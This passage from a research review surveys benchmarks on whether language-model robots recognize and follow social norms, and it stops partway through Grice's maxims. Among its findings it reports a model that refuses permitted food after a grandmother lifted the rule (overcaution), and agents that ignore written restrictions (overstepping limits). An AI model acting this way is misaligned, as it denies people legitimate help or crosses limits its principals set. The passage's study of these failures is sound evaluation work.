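Other research suggests that models can identify norms when asked directly. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models thirty stories of about 100 words and asked which norm each story involved. Over 96% of the answers were correct. The test was easy because it covered only five well-known norms, such as knocking before entering a room and keeping one's place in a line, and each story focused on its norm. The result doesn't show that the models know what to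 do with decorative plates. But it makes a general lack of norm knowledge a less likely explanation for the SNIC scores, and *NormAct* also suggests that models have trouble using norms rather than knowing them.

Abrams and colleagues also found that models that did well on some categories tended to do badly on others. One such pair was cooking with clean tools and putting hazards before dirty items. They think this shows that models rank norms wrongly. However, with twelve models and 36 pairs of categories, about two correlations would look significant by chance alone. A difference between models is also weak evidence of how any one model weighs two norms against each other.

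A better experiment would ask the model to name the relevant norm before it chooses an object. If it names the right norm and still picks the wrong mug, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it. The researchers could also list a hundred plausible norms instead of only the nine that the scenes are based on, so the model would have to find the relevant ones.

### Norms or just goals

It is also unclear how many of the scenes need a norm. Someone who lives alone, with nobody to disapprove, would still prefer a clean mug. A robot could choose correctly by working out what the speaker is trying to do and which object would help.

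Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system on this principle. It considers each goal the speaker might have, works out how someone with that goal would probably act, and uses a language model to estimate how likely that person would be to say what the speaker said. In simplified form,

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal).

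Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to the speaker wanting to serve coffee and 50% to them wanting to wash up, and then sees them fill the coffee machine. If a person serving coffee would do this with probability 0.6 and a person washing up with probability 0.1, and both would be equally likely to ask for a mug, the probability that the speaker is serving coffee rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 86%. The robot then passes the clean mug without using any norm. In a colored-key puzzle and a simulated household, the system inferred people's goals more accurately than GPT-4V, and its judgments were close to those of human raters.

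Goals and norms conflict when the object that would serve the speaker's purpose belongs to someone else or is meant only for display. A decorative plate, for example, can hold food. A plate that a guest is still eating from is dirty, so a robot that knows only that the speaker wants clean dishes may take it away. Tan and colleagues' method could assign a penalty to taking the plate, but somebody would need a norm to set that penalty. Only four of SNIC's 51 original scenes are about decorative items or items in use. Most of the others concern clean and dirty things, and a model could often solve them from the speaker's goal alone.

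### What the SNIC results support

The best-supported finding is that a capable model can apply written norms to a described scene. GPT-4.1 did so almost without error across all nine categories, and even the smaller models mostly improved. However, the result only covers text descriptions in which every object already has a label such as "dirty".

Without the list, about half the time these models chose a different object from the one the researchers expected. A designer with particular norms in mind shouldn't assume that such a model will follow them unprompted. But the result doesn't show that the models lacked the norms, and it is poor evidence about leading models. Ten of the twelve had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. GPT-4.1, the strongest of the twelve, is well out of date.

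Newer models should be scored more fairly, and Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) suggest a method in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, a study of how models classify TikTok posts. When people agree on a question, they score the model against the majority answer. Otherwise, they compare the model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer. If six people in ten think the speaker means the clean spatula, a model that gives this answer a probability of 0.6 has an error of (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0, while a model that is certain of it has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Under SNIC's current scoring, the certain model would get full marks.

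Researchers could also write some scenes in which common sense identifies the object and others in which it doesn't. *It Depends* (2025) describes a test that does this with questions such as "Why can it fly?". If the passage mentions a helicopter and a drum, "it" must be the helicopter, but if an owl is mentioned too, common sense can't settle the question. In a kitchen, the clear scene could have one clean mug among dirty ones, and the ambiguous scene could have two clean mugs.

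### When the robot should ask

A robot with two equally suitable mugs in front of it can ask which one the speaker wants. SNIC deliberately leaves this option out to test what models can infer from the scene alone. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) includes it, and sorts 1,000 ambiguous kitchen requests by whether a robot ought to ask. The robot should ask whether the speaker wants a ceramic mug or a glass one, because only the speaker knows which they prefer. It shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, since anyone who wants them unwashed can be expected to mention it. Questions about safety fall in between, because people mind an obvious question less when a mistake could hurt someone. All the methods that Ivanova and colleagues tested for deciding when to ask had difficulty with the dataset.

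Newer models still differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions about where to place pieces. When given pictures of the scene, GPT-5 asked on 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 also tended to ask at useful moments, with questions on 22.3% of the turns where a human partner had placed the wrong piece and 11.1% of the turns where the human had placed the right one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether their questions were well timed.

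## Following a norm that the instruction does not mention

Many requests don't indicate that a norm matters. For example, a robot sent to a trash bin across the road can walk straight across or take the longer route by the crosswalk. Both routes lead to the bin, and the instruction doesn't specify which to take. By contrast, a request for a mug when two are clean is plainly ambiguous, so the robot can ask which one the speaker wants.

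A robot that walks straight across may have failed at any of three points:

- It doesn't know the norm. If someone asked its model whether pedestrians should use a nearby crosswalk, the model would answer no.
- It knows the norm but doesn't notice that it applies. The crosswalk is in the camera image, but the model never connects it with the errand.
- It notices, but its plan doesn't change. The model may even write that one should use the crosswalk and then output a route straight across.

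Each failure needs a different fix. Adding norms to the robot's memory helps only with the first failure. Surveys of how appropriate a behavior is also test only for the first, and the scenes by Abrams and colleagues include labels such as "dirty", which leave the model much less to notice on its own.

### How NormAct tests a planner

*NormAct* covers all three points. It contains 550 scenes in a 3D simulator, 50 for each of 11 task types. Every scene has an ordinary goal and a norm that the instruction leaves out. In one, the robot has to wash its hands at a sink where the water is running. In another, it has to collect a toy bear from a pickup point where people are standing in line.

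The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners. Each planner received the goal, a first-person picture, a copy of the picture with every usable object numbered, and a list of 18 commands, such as moving to an object, taking it or speaking to someone. It returned a sequence of commands, received a new picture after the simulator carried them out, and could continue for up to three rounds.

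The goal and the norm are scored separately, and a third score counts the trials that satisfied both. Only the planner's commands count, so it gets no credit for writing that it should be polite. A violation along the way counts against the planner even if the robot ends up in the right place. A program does most of the scoring from the commands and the state of the scene, but for four task types GPT-4o-mini judges what the planner said. A human checker agreed with the automatic scoring on 238 of 240 outputs.

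### What a hint changes

When the instruction did not mention the norm, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then added a norm cue, text that hints at the norm or states it. For the road, the category cue is "Please follow traffic rules", and the specific cue tells the planner to use the crosswalk. GPT-4o-mini also assigned a cause to each failure. The table gives percentages of all trials.

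| | No cue | Category cue | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the norm | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| Followed the norm and reached the goal | 20.3 | 34.5 | 50.6 |
| Failed: didn't recognize the norm | 47.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
| Failed: satisfied the goal or the norm at the other's expense | 6.8 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| Failed: other causes | 25.6 | 14.7 | 15.0 |

The category cue "traffic rules" doesn't include the rules themselves, so a planner that improved after reading it had to supply the relevant rule. The planner evidently knew the norm but hadn't used it before.

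As the cues became more explicit, failures to recognize the norm gave way to failures to combine it with the goal. The trend is believable, but the labels are rough. A researcher checked 120 of the automatic labels, with each label visible, and agreed with 97. Oddly, 12.5% of trials count as failures to recognize a norm that the prompt had just stated, and some of these were surely failures of another kind.

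### Results for the eleven tasks

The averages hide very different results. Each figure here is the percentage of 150 trials, fifty for each planner.

| Task | Norm, no cue | Norm, category cue | Norm, stated rule | Norm and goal, no cue | Norm and goal, stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Wait in line | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 9.3 | 32.0 |
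| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| Give way to someone | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 38.0 | 97.0 |
| Approach before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 74.7 |
| Turn off the faucet | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 38.7 |
| Put the mop back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Wash the used bowl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 | 47.3 |
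| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 59.3 |
| Offer an elder the seat first | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 49.3 |

Without a cue, the planners never put the mop back or washed the bowl, although they cleaned the floor in 62.7% of trials and ate the bread in 64.7%. Both norms require an action after the goal is complete. The scene ends when the planner decides it has finished, so a planner that stops after eating the bread has broken the norm. Strict scoring partly explains the zeros, since many considerate people leave a bowl to wash later, but even with an explicit rule the planners washed fewer than half of the bowls.

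The crosswalk is the clearest case of a norm that planners were told about and still didn't follow. Stating the rule raised compliant trials from 56 to 58 out of 150. Planners can't draw a route in this simulator. They can turn or name an object to move to, so they have to find a stop that leads the robot over the crosswalk. They may fail at this step, although the researchers confirmed that every scene has a solution.

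Some high scores for following a norm come from planners that do nothing and so fail at their goal. When the prompt included the rule against interrupting, planners followed it in 92.7% of trials, but in half of all trials they did so without asking anyone for directions. Success at both the goal and the norm fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

In the giving-way task, the robot's target is a toy bear near a person. The robot breaks the norm if it goes for the bear without first speaking to the person, so a planner that politely steered around them in silence would fail. The stated rule includes an instruction to "politely communicate", so part of the rise to 97% may come from revealing what the scoring program checks.

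### Scene descriptions against retrieved norms

The researchers compared six versions of the prompt, all with Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, to find out what kind of information planners lack. Three are described above. The fourth describes the relevant facts of the scene without giving the rule. For the road, it mentions a marked crossing between the robot and its destination. The fifth adds general norms from the NormBank dataset. A search program puts the five entries that best match the task, the visible objects and the location into the prompt. The sixth uses text from a trained model, NormPredictor.

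| Text added to Gemini 3 Pro's prompt | Goal | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category cue | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Stated rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's text | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description raised norm compliance to 67.1%, almost as high as the rule itself did, while the retrieved norms made hardly any difference. Gemini could usually work out the rule once the facts were in words, so it can't have lacked the norm in most of these scenes.

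This comparison favors the descriptions because the people who wrote them knew the answer and picked the facts that mattered. Some descriptions also come close to stating the norm. The one for the private room says the robot needs to consider whether to enter even though the door is open, and the one for a friend's drink says the drink appears to be somebody's personal belonging.

The retrieval result is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant. If a search for the road scene returned norms about trash bins, Gemini's failure to use them would not show whether a relevant norm would have helped. The result is stronger evidence against this search of NormBank with this planner than against written norms in general. The evidence that Gemini already knew the norms comes from the descriptions and the category cue, so it does not depend on the retrieval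 test.

### NormPredictor

Nobody can write a description for every scene a robot meets, so the researchers trained a small vision-language model, NormPredictor, to write them. An image generator made 100 first-person pictures for each of the eleven task types. GPT-5.4 received each picture with the task and its norm, and wrote two sentences describing the scene and connecting it to the norm. NormPredictor learned to produce such sentences from the picture alone. In the tests, NormPredictor receives the robot's view and the goal, and Gemini receives the text that NormPredictor writes.

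NormPredictor's text described the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but Gemini often failed to act on it. In the private-room scenes, 94% of the texts were correct, yet Gemini satisfied both the goal and the norm in only 16% of scenes. In the running-faucet scenes, the figures were 72% and 20%. Most of Gemini's failures in these two tasks therefore occurred even though the text was correct.

The researchers also withheld the picture from NormPredictor while Gemini still saw the scene. Norm compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, goal achievement from 74.2% to 31.6%, and success at both from 46.0% to 15.8%. The last figure is below the 19.5% Gemini achieved with no cue, so a bad cue can reduce performance.

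The paper presents the drop as evidence that NormPredictor uses the picture. It probably does, but it had never been trained without one and might produce poor text from any unfamiliar input. A better test would give it a picture of the same pickup point with nobody in line and check whether it still outputs an instruction to wait.

Another reason to try this is that NormPredictor was trained on the same eleven task types as the test, and every training picture illustrated a norm. It may do badly on a norm it wasn't trained on, or predict norms where none apply. NormAct can't reveal the second problem because all its scenes contain a norm, so a planner would lose no points for asking permission before touching its own owner's mop.

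### Where the bottleneck is

The researchers conclude that planners mostly fail to recognize that the relevant norm applies to the scene. This seems right for norm compliance, at least for Gemini, but noticing the norm is only part of the difficulty. When the prompt stated the rule, so that planners did not have to know or notice it, they still failed at the goal, the norm or both in 49.4% of trials, compared with 79.7% without a cue. Some of the remaining failures have nothing to do with norms, since planners also fail at ordinary errands. Others come from the difficulty of fitting the norm into a plan that still works.

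"Noticing" also covers two abilities. A planner might not detect the crosswalk in the picture, or might detect it but fail to treat it as relevant to the plan. A written description helps in both cases, so the experiment can't separate them. Asking the planner to list what it sees before it plans would help tell them apart.

The researchers also did not ask the planners directly about the norms. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of moral choices by language models, uses a design that would fill this gap. In each scenario, the model first judges an action as an outside observer and then faces a matching situation as the one who acts. Models sometimes call an action wrong and then take it. Researchers could apply this design to NormAct's scenes by showing a planner another robot walking straight across the road, asking whether that was acceptable, and then sending the planner on the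 same errand. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in simple grid worlds, where some failures came from how models turned information into action, not from missing information.

All of NormAct's scenes are synthetic and short, and the robot's movements always work as commanded. On real streets, the light can be poor, people move around and the robot may stumble, so the scores probably overstate how well the planners would do there. The six-way comparison might also give different results with another planner.

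### Later models

Nobody appears to have published NormAct results for the newest models, but related tests suggest that models have become much better at using written norms they are given. In the Lunar New Year episodes by Kim and colleagues, the robot has the household's rules from the start, but requests don't mention them, so the planner has to identify which rule matters. GPT-4o passed 37% of these episodes, GPT-6 Astra 85% and Claude Fable 5.2 87%. GPT-4o scored low partly because it often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak.

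Kim and colleagues also reversed the rules in eleven episodes, for example by having children served before elders. Of 57 passes under the original rules, 56 were still passes under the reversed ones. The models that succeeded were therefore using the rules rather than relying on knowledge of Korean custom.

Models still fail at the same three points, though less often. In one episode, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue one, which his wife keeps for guests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 pointed this out, but GPT-5.6 Sol replied "All right, Arthur." In another, Emma wants something filling before an exam, and a house rule forbids seaweed soup on exam days. GPT-6 Astra avoided the soup, agreed on rice cakes and wished her luck, but never fetched the cakes. Kimi K3 noticed that the rice cakes were ceremony food and refused to give her any, although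 the norm no longer applied because her grandmother had already said that everyone could share them.

Software agents show a similar pattern. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on requests that look harmless but would cross a boundary. When the boundary was an unstated social norm, the agents mostly failed to recognize it, even though they had all the information they needed. Agents also found written restrictions or approvals and still did everything the user had asked.

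A household may also have norms that no model could know in advance. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty invented, arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or how a line should bend. A model spends 200 steps in a small grid world among other agents, and a red cross appears over any agent that breaks the norm. The model then has to complete new tasks without a violation. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3% of test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it reached 90.7%. It appears to have had much less trouble acting on a stated norm in a grid world than NormAct's planners had in their tasks, perhaps because the models are newer or because moving one square is easier than mopping a floor.

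The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others penalized, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised its conclusion only after one of its own moves received a red cross. A robot that learned this way would learn a family's habits mostly by violating them.

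## Recognizing from camera images that a norm applies

A robot can know every rule of a household or workplace and still break one because it misreads what is in front of its camera. Suppose a café robot has the correct norm for clearing tables, which is to remove only the cups that customers have finished with. It comes to a table with a half-full cup of coffee and an empty chair with a coat hanging over it. The coat's owner is at the counter buying food, but the robot's vision-language model concludes that the customer has left, so the robot pours the coffee away.

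The robot had the right action for the condition "the customer has left" (C in the notation C → D(A)), but the condition was false, so teaching it more norms would not have prevented its mistake with the coffee. The model may have detected the coat without connecting it to the cup.

### What the camera has to show

Many conditions in everyday norms are relations between people, things and places, which a camera shows only indirectly.

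- Ownership rarely leaves a visible mark. A cup within reach of someone's chair is probably theirs, but a flatmate's favorite mug looks like any other mug in the cupboard.
- Roles may show in a uniform or a name badge, or in which side of the counter a person is standing on.
- An ongoing activity can look like nothing at all. Two people sitting in silence may be resting, or they may have just had an argument.
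- A line depends on spacing and direction. Someone reading the menu a step behind the last customer may or may not be in it.
- A private room can have an open door.

Some of these conditions show only over time. In a still picture, a person joining a line looks much like a person walking past it. *RobotEQ-Video* reports that people judged a robot's possible actions better from a single frame than from text alone, and better still from the whole video.

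### Choosing the next action in a video

The EgoNormia benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question has five options, including "none", for what the person wearing the camera should do next. The model chooses the most appropriate action and then the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping conflicts with staying safe, and the right answer is to get to dry ground first.

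The table shows how often models got both the action and the justification right. In one condition they received only the question, in another a description of the scene written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and in the third the video itself.

| | Question only | With description | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | – | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
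| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| People | – | – | 92.4% |

Without the video, the models scored below the 25.3% they would have got by giving the same answer every time, probably because the researchers had removed questions that models could answer without it. The video mattered much less when models had to list all the sensible actions. GPT-4o's lists overlapped with people's by 55.9% without the video and 59.6% with it. It could evidently tell from the wording which actions are sensible in general, but not which one suited the particular scene.

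To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 of the questions. They attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. Sometimes the model treated an unacceptable action as acceptable, and sometimes it prioritized the wrong norm. Prioritizing the wrong norm made up a larger share of errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for the weaker GPT-4o, and a larger share still for people.

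This breakdown probably understates how often errors start with misreading the image. The researchers use "perception" for abilities such as recognizing objects, and count misinterpreting the situation separately. By that definition, a model that detected the cup, the chair and the coat but concluded that the customer had left would have perceived the café correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro made a similar mistake when it took one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift, which would be appropriate in a gym.

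The researchers produced the wrong answers by altering key details of each scene and having a model generate actions that would suit the altered version. Someone who picks such an answer may therefore know the norms well but be mistaken about one detail of the scene.

Some of EgoNormia's answer labels are also doubtful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, had people review the labels, and the reviewers often disagreed with them, mostly because the labeled action neglected safety or coordination. In a lawn-mowing scene, for example, the labeled action dealt with a later cleanup step instead of the immediate danger from the mower. The models' scores are therefore a rough guide to how often they would choose badly.

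For their own test, Li and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice format. Annotators watched 190 clips and wrote down the visible facts, the reasons those facts give, and the actions the reasons support, in that order. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 for the list of reasonable actions but only 0.61 for the best one. A model has to produce the same kind of list, and its score is

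R = (actions × facts × links)^(1/3),

where "links" measures whether each action rests on the right facts and reasons. A model with 0.9 for actions, 0.9 for facts and 0.3 for links would score 0.62. The twelve models tested often named plausible actions and relevant facts, but had trouble connecting them. Such a model might leave the coffee on the table because the cup is half full, and then also leave one that a customer has abandoned.

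### Judging what a robot may do

EgoNormia covers what a person should do, while *RobotEQ* tests judgments of robot behavior in 1,812 synthetic and 223 real images of settings such as shops, homes and pharmacies. At least three people labeled each behavior as proper or improper. The researchers removed behaviors that were implausible or could be judged without the image, which left 3,171.

The main measure of agreement, from *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is the probability that the model gives the same answer as a randomly chosen annotator. Suppose two of three annotators think the robot should offer a crying customer a tissue. The model scores 2/3 if it agrees with them and 1/3 if it disagrees. If all three annotators agree, the model scores 1 or 0. Nobody can reach 100% when annotators are divided, so a weighted version also divides each score by the share of annotators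 who gave the most common answer. The possible scores in the tissue example then become 1 and 1/2.

The table also gives the macro-F1, which compares the model's judgments with the majority verdict. The F1 score for proper behaviors combines the share of behaviors the model calls proper that are proper with the share of all proper behaviors that it identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching one for improper behaviors.

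| | Agreement, synthetic | Agreement, real | Macro-F1, synthetic | Macro-F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.0% | 83.1% | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.6% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.7% | 65.3% | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.4% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 66.2% |

GPT-5.5 was the best model overall, but only slightly better than an open model small enough to run on a robot. GPT-5.5 matched the majority verdict on 73.7% of the synthetic items. Since 63% of all behaviors are proper, a program that approved everything would match the majority about 63% of the time. Small differences on the real images mean little. UGround, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in locating things in images, had the highest macro-F1 there, 76.5%, but its agreement with individual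 annotators was only 64.2%.

GPT-5.5 both approved inappropriate actions and rejected appropriate ones. When children reached for dangerous drugs in a pharmacy, it approved of the robot blocking their hands with its body, which annotators found too forceful. In a counseling room where the visitors had fallen silent after a quarrel, it rejected offering water and going to the tissue box to be ready to hand out a tissue. In both scenes, it seems to have recognized what was happening but misjudged how much the robot should intervene.

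The scores come from clean images, which a robot's camera may not supply. When the researchers blurred the images or added fisheye distortion, nearly all the models they tested did worse, and the fisheye distortion caused the largest drops.

On the later video benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 79.5% over four measures, compared with 86.9% for people. This gap isn't comparable with the larger one on the still images, because the video benchmark excludes every action on which annotators lacked a strong consensus. A robot that relied on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 would more often fail to help than intrude. On the synthetic videos, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 26% of the actions that people considered proper and accepted 15% of those they considered improper. Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious, at 35% and 12%.

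Even a perfect reading of a scene doesn't always determine what a robot should do, because people can prefer different actions. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at 1,800 scenes, each with five acceptable robot actions, and marked the ones they preferred. These were preferences rather than norms, and they varied a lot, but the researchers had picked the ten from twenty volunteers because their questionnaire answers differed most. The model that scored best without profiles of these people improved from 65.6 to 74.8 when given them. That is a best-case figure, since the paper reports whichever selection of profile information worked best for each person and model.

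### When written norms help

*RobotEQ* also tried adding social knowledge to the prompt by retrieving the matching document for each question. The documents cover subjects such as how much distance people like to keep, and were drafted with help from a language model and then revised by experts. The table shows macro-F1 on the synthetic images.

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
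| Phi-4 Multimodal | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 60.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| GUI-G2 7B | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.6 | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4% | 72.2% |

These improvements occurred only in the weaker models, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistent. For GPT-5.5, the documents raised the cost of each query by about half without changing its results.

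Retrieval also helped GPT-4o on EgoNormia. When Rezaei and colleagues gave it five solved examples from similar scenes, the share of questions on which it got both the action and the justification right rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. For the choice of action alone, however, random examples raised the score from 44.9% to 51.0%, and similar ones raised it to 54.5%. Much of the gain in choosing actions therefore came from seeing any examples at all, not from learning the relevant norm.

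In NormAct, by contrast, norms retrieved from NormBank barely helped the planner. One likely reason for the difference is that the planner was a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro. Strong models gained nothing in *RobotEQ* either, presumably because the documents contained little that the models hadn't already learned.

The tasks differ too. A *RobotEQ* question about whether the robot may block a child's hands already points to the behavior in doubt, so a general rule about children is easy to apply. NormAct's planner was given an errand and had to detect without prompting that any behavior was in doubt. The retrieved texts also differed, since the *RobotEQ* documents were guidance written for robots and the NormBank entries were short descriptions of human behavior. Testing NormAct's planner with the *RobotEQ* documents, and a weaker planner with NormBank, would show which of these differences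 matters most.

None of these methods corrects a misread scene. If the café robot's software mistook a table for an abandoned one and searched for norms about abandoned tables, it would find that staff should clear them promptly. The robot would still pour the coffee away, and the norm it found would seem to support the mistake.

### The same story in words and pictures

If the difficulty lies in reading the scene, models should do better when the scene is described in words. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by turning each of their thirty short stories about norms into a four-panel comic strip. Five models answered the same eight questions about each version, such as whether someone broke the norm and whether anyone scolded them. On average, they answered 95.3% correctly for the text and 83.6% for the strips. GPT-4o's accuracy fell least, from 98.8% to 92.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick's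 fell from 92.0% to 76.7%.

Part of the drop comes from the pictures. GPT-4o generated the strips from the stories, and a drawing can leave unclear something the text made clear, such as that a bystander's gesture was meant as praise. Two of the paper's authors set the answer key. An outside reader who checked the six stories about knocking agreed with the key on every question for the text and on 95.8% for the strips. A second reader, who checked the stories about standing in line, agreed on 97.9% for the text and 95.8% for the strips. The readers thus lost about four and two points, while the models lost nearly twelve, but this comparison covers only two readers and twelve stories.

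GPT-4o might also have had an advantage with pictures it had drawn, so the researchers redrew the littering strips with another image generator. GPT-4o still did best. Comic strips are easier to interpret than footage from a robot's camera in one respect, because the artist has already chosen the four moments that matter. Performance may drop more with real footage, as it did when Wachowiak and colleagues replaced written descriptions of robot videos with frames and a transcript.

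Text descriptions help only if they include the right detail. On EgoNormia, GPT-4o scored 39.8% with the video but only 21.0% with another model's description. NormAct's descriptions, which were written by people who knew the relevant norm, helped a great deal. In *RobotEQ-Video*, the prompts used to generate the synthetic videos list fine visual details. When the researchers added these details to a Qwen model's input, its judgments improved, so it had evidently missed some of them in the video or not treated them as important.

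### Positions and paths

To follow norms about space, a robot must work out where people are, which way they are moving and what they are looking at. *RobotEQ* includes 3,300 questions that test this, with four regions or paths marked on each image. In one question, a service robot has to cross a room without disturbing an event. GPT-5.5 included in its answer the path farthest from the guests, which led through the photographer's shot. The large commercial models had no clear advantage over smaller open ones on these questions, and all of them did worse than people.

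Munje and colleagues studied the same abilities in crowds. They used 60 short sequences recorded by robots that human operators were steering among pedestrians. Scenes averaged between six and seven people. At least five people answered questions about each sequence, 4,968 questions in all. The questions covered where a person was, how they were moving, and whether the robot and the person were responding to each other. The models received the same camera images as the human participants, along with a map of the scene from above. Numbered circles marked each pedestrian in the images and on the map.

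Even with this help, the best model agreed with people less often than a simple rule-based program or the most common human answer did. The models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, so the result is out of date as a measure of what models can do. It still suggests having a tracking program supply positions and directions and leaving the model to work out what they mean, such as that three people standing a meter apart are waiting for something.

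### When to step in

A robot that offers help has to judge whether a person wants it, and people often show this only briefly. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a trash barrel on wheels that approached people in a university café for five days while a researcher in the corner secretly steered it. The researchers then built a system to make the decisions instead and ran it on recordings from two of the days.

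When simple detectors register a glance toward the robot, or the robot comes within 1.2 meters of someone, the software sends a few seconds of video to a vision-language model. The model describes the person's behavior and chooses whether the robot should approach, leave or wait for a clearer sign. Because the model is queried only at these moments, the test recordings took 129 queries, compared with 487 for checking every visible person every two seconds. The glance detector picked the right moment for 43 of 53 people, while a system that used distance alone did so for 18.

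On 108 clips that began with a glance, the model described the person's behavior correctly 60% of the time but chose the right action 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the prompting method. A description can be wrong about a detail, such as a second glance, and still support the correct conclusion that the person isn't interested. Some of the difference may also be luck, since the model had only three actions to choose from. One expert, who had also helped label the recordings, did all the scoring.

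The robot's option to wait matters because models tend to commit to an interpretation too early. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models on 357 first-person videos of encounters in places such as markets and shops. The models saw each video only up to the moment of the question. When it wasn't yet possible to tell what the other person wanted, the right answer was "insufficient evidence". Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model overall, guessed a specific intention in 42% of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 57%.

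Models did much better at judging an encounter once it was over, with the best scoring 0.92 out of 1 on whether people had respected norms of distance, physical behavior and conversation. But violations are rare in these videos, so a model can score well by usually answering that nobody broke a norm. On a separate measure where this strategy earns no credit, the best score for detecting violations was 0.59.

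Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model got the whole reaction right: whether to step in, what kind of action to take, and exactly what to do or say. The best model managed this in 14.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11.1%. Several models reached 14.4%, almost as high as the best, evidently by never stepping in. If doing nothing is correct in a share p of cases, a model that never steps in gets a share p of reactions completely right. Its F1 score is 2p ÷ (1 + p) for cases where it should hold back and 0 for cases where it should act, which average to p ÷ (1 + p). With p = 0.144, the average is 0.126, which is exactly what these models scored.

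Choosing a suitable response also seems harder than understanding the person. *SocialCoAct* contains questions about real conversations, though most are about speech and gesture and have little to do with norms. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the speaker's intention 83% of the time, but chose the gestures that people considered fitting only 63% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 80% and 72%.

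Having a model reason longer before answering doesn't reliably help. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning left one Qwen model's overall score unchanged and lowered another's by 6.4 points. It improved performance on some tasks, such as locating what a person was looking at, but made the models worse at holding back when the evidence was incomplete. The researchers suggest that when a model lacks enough visual information, longer reasoning leads it to substitute words for the missing evidence and abandon a correct first answer.

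## Norms of conversation for robots that speak

A robot that interprets a scene correctly may still break the norms of conversation when it speaks about it. Suppose a dinner guest asks a household robot whether there is any more wine. It replies, "Yes, there are two bottles in the hall cupboard, but Anna is saving one for her birthday because it cost her £60." The reply is true and tells the guest where to find the wine, but it gives far more information than they wanted and makes it awkward to accept a glass.

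### What listeners expect of a speaker

The philosopher H. P. Grice argued that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate. He divided this expectation into four maxims:

- quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more;
- quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for;
- relation: be relevant;
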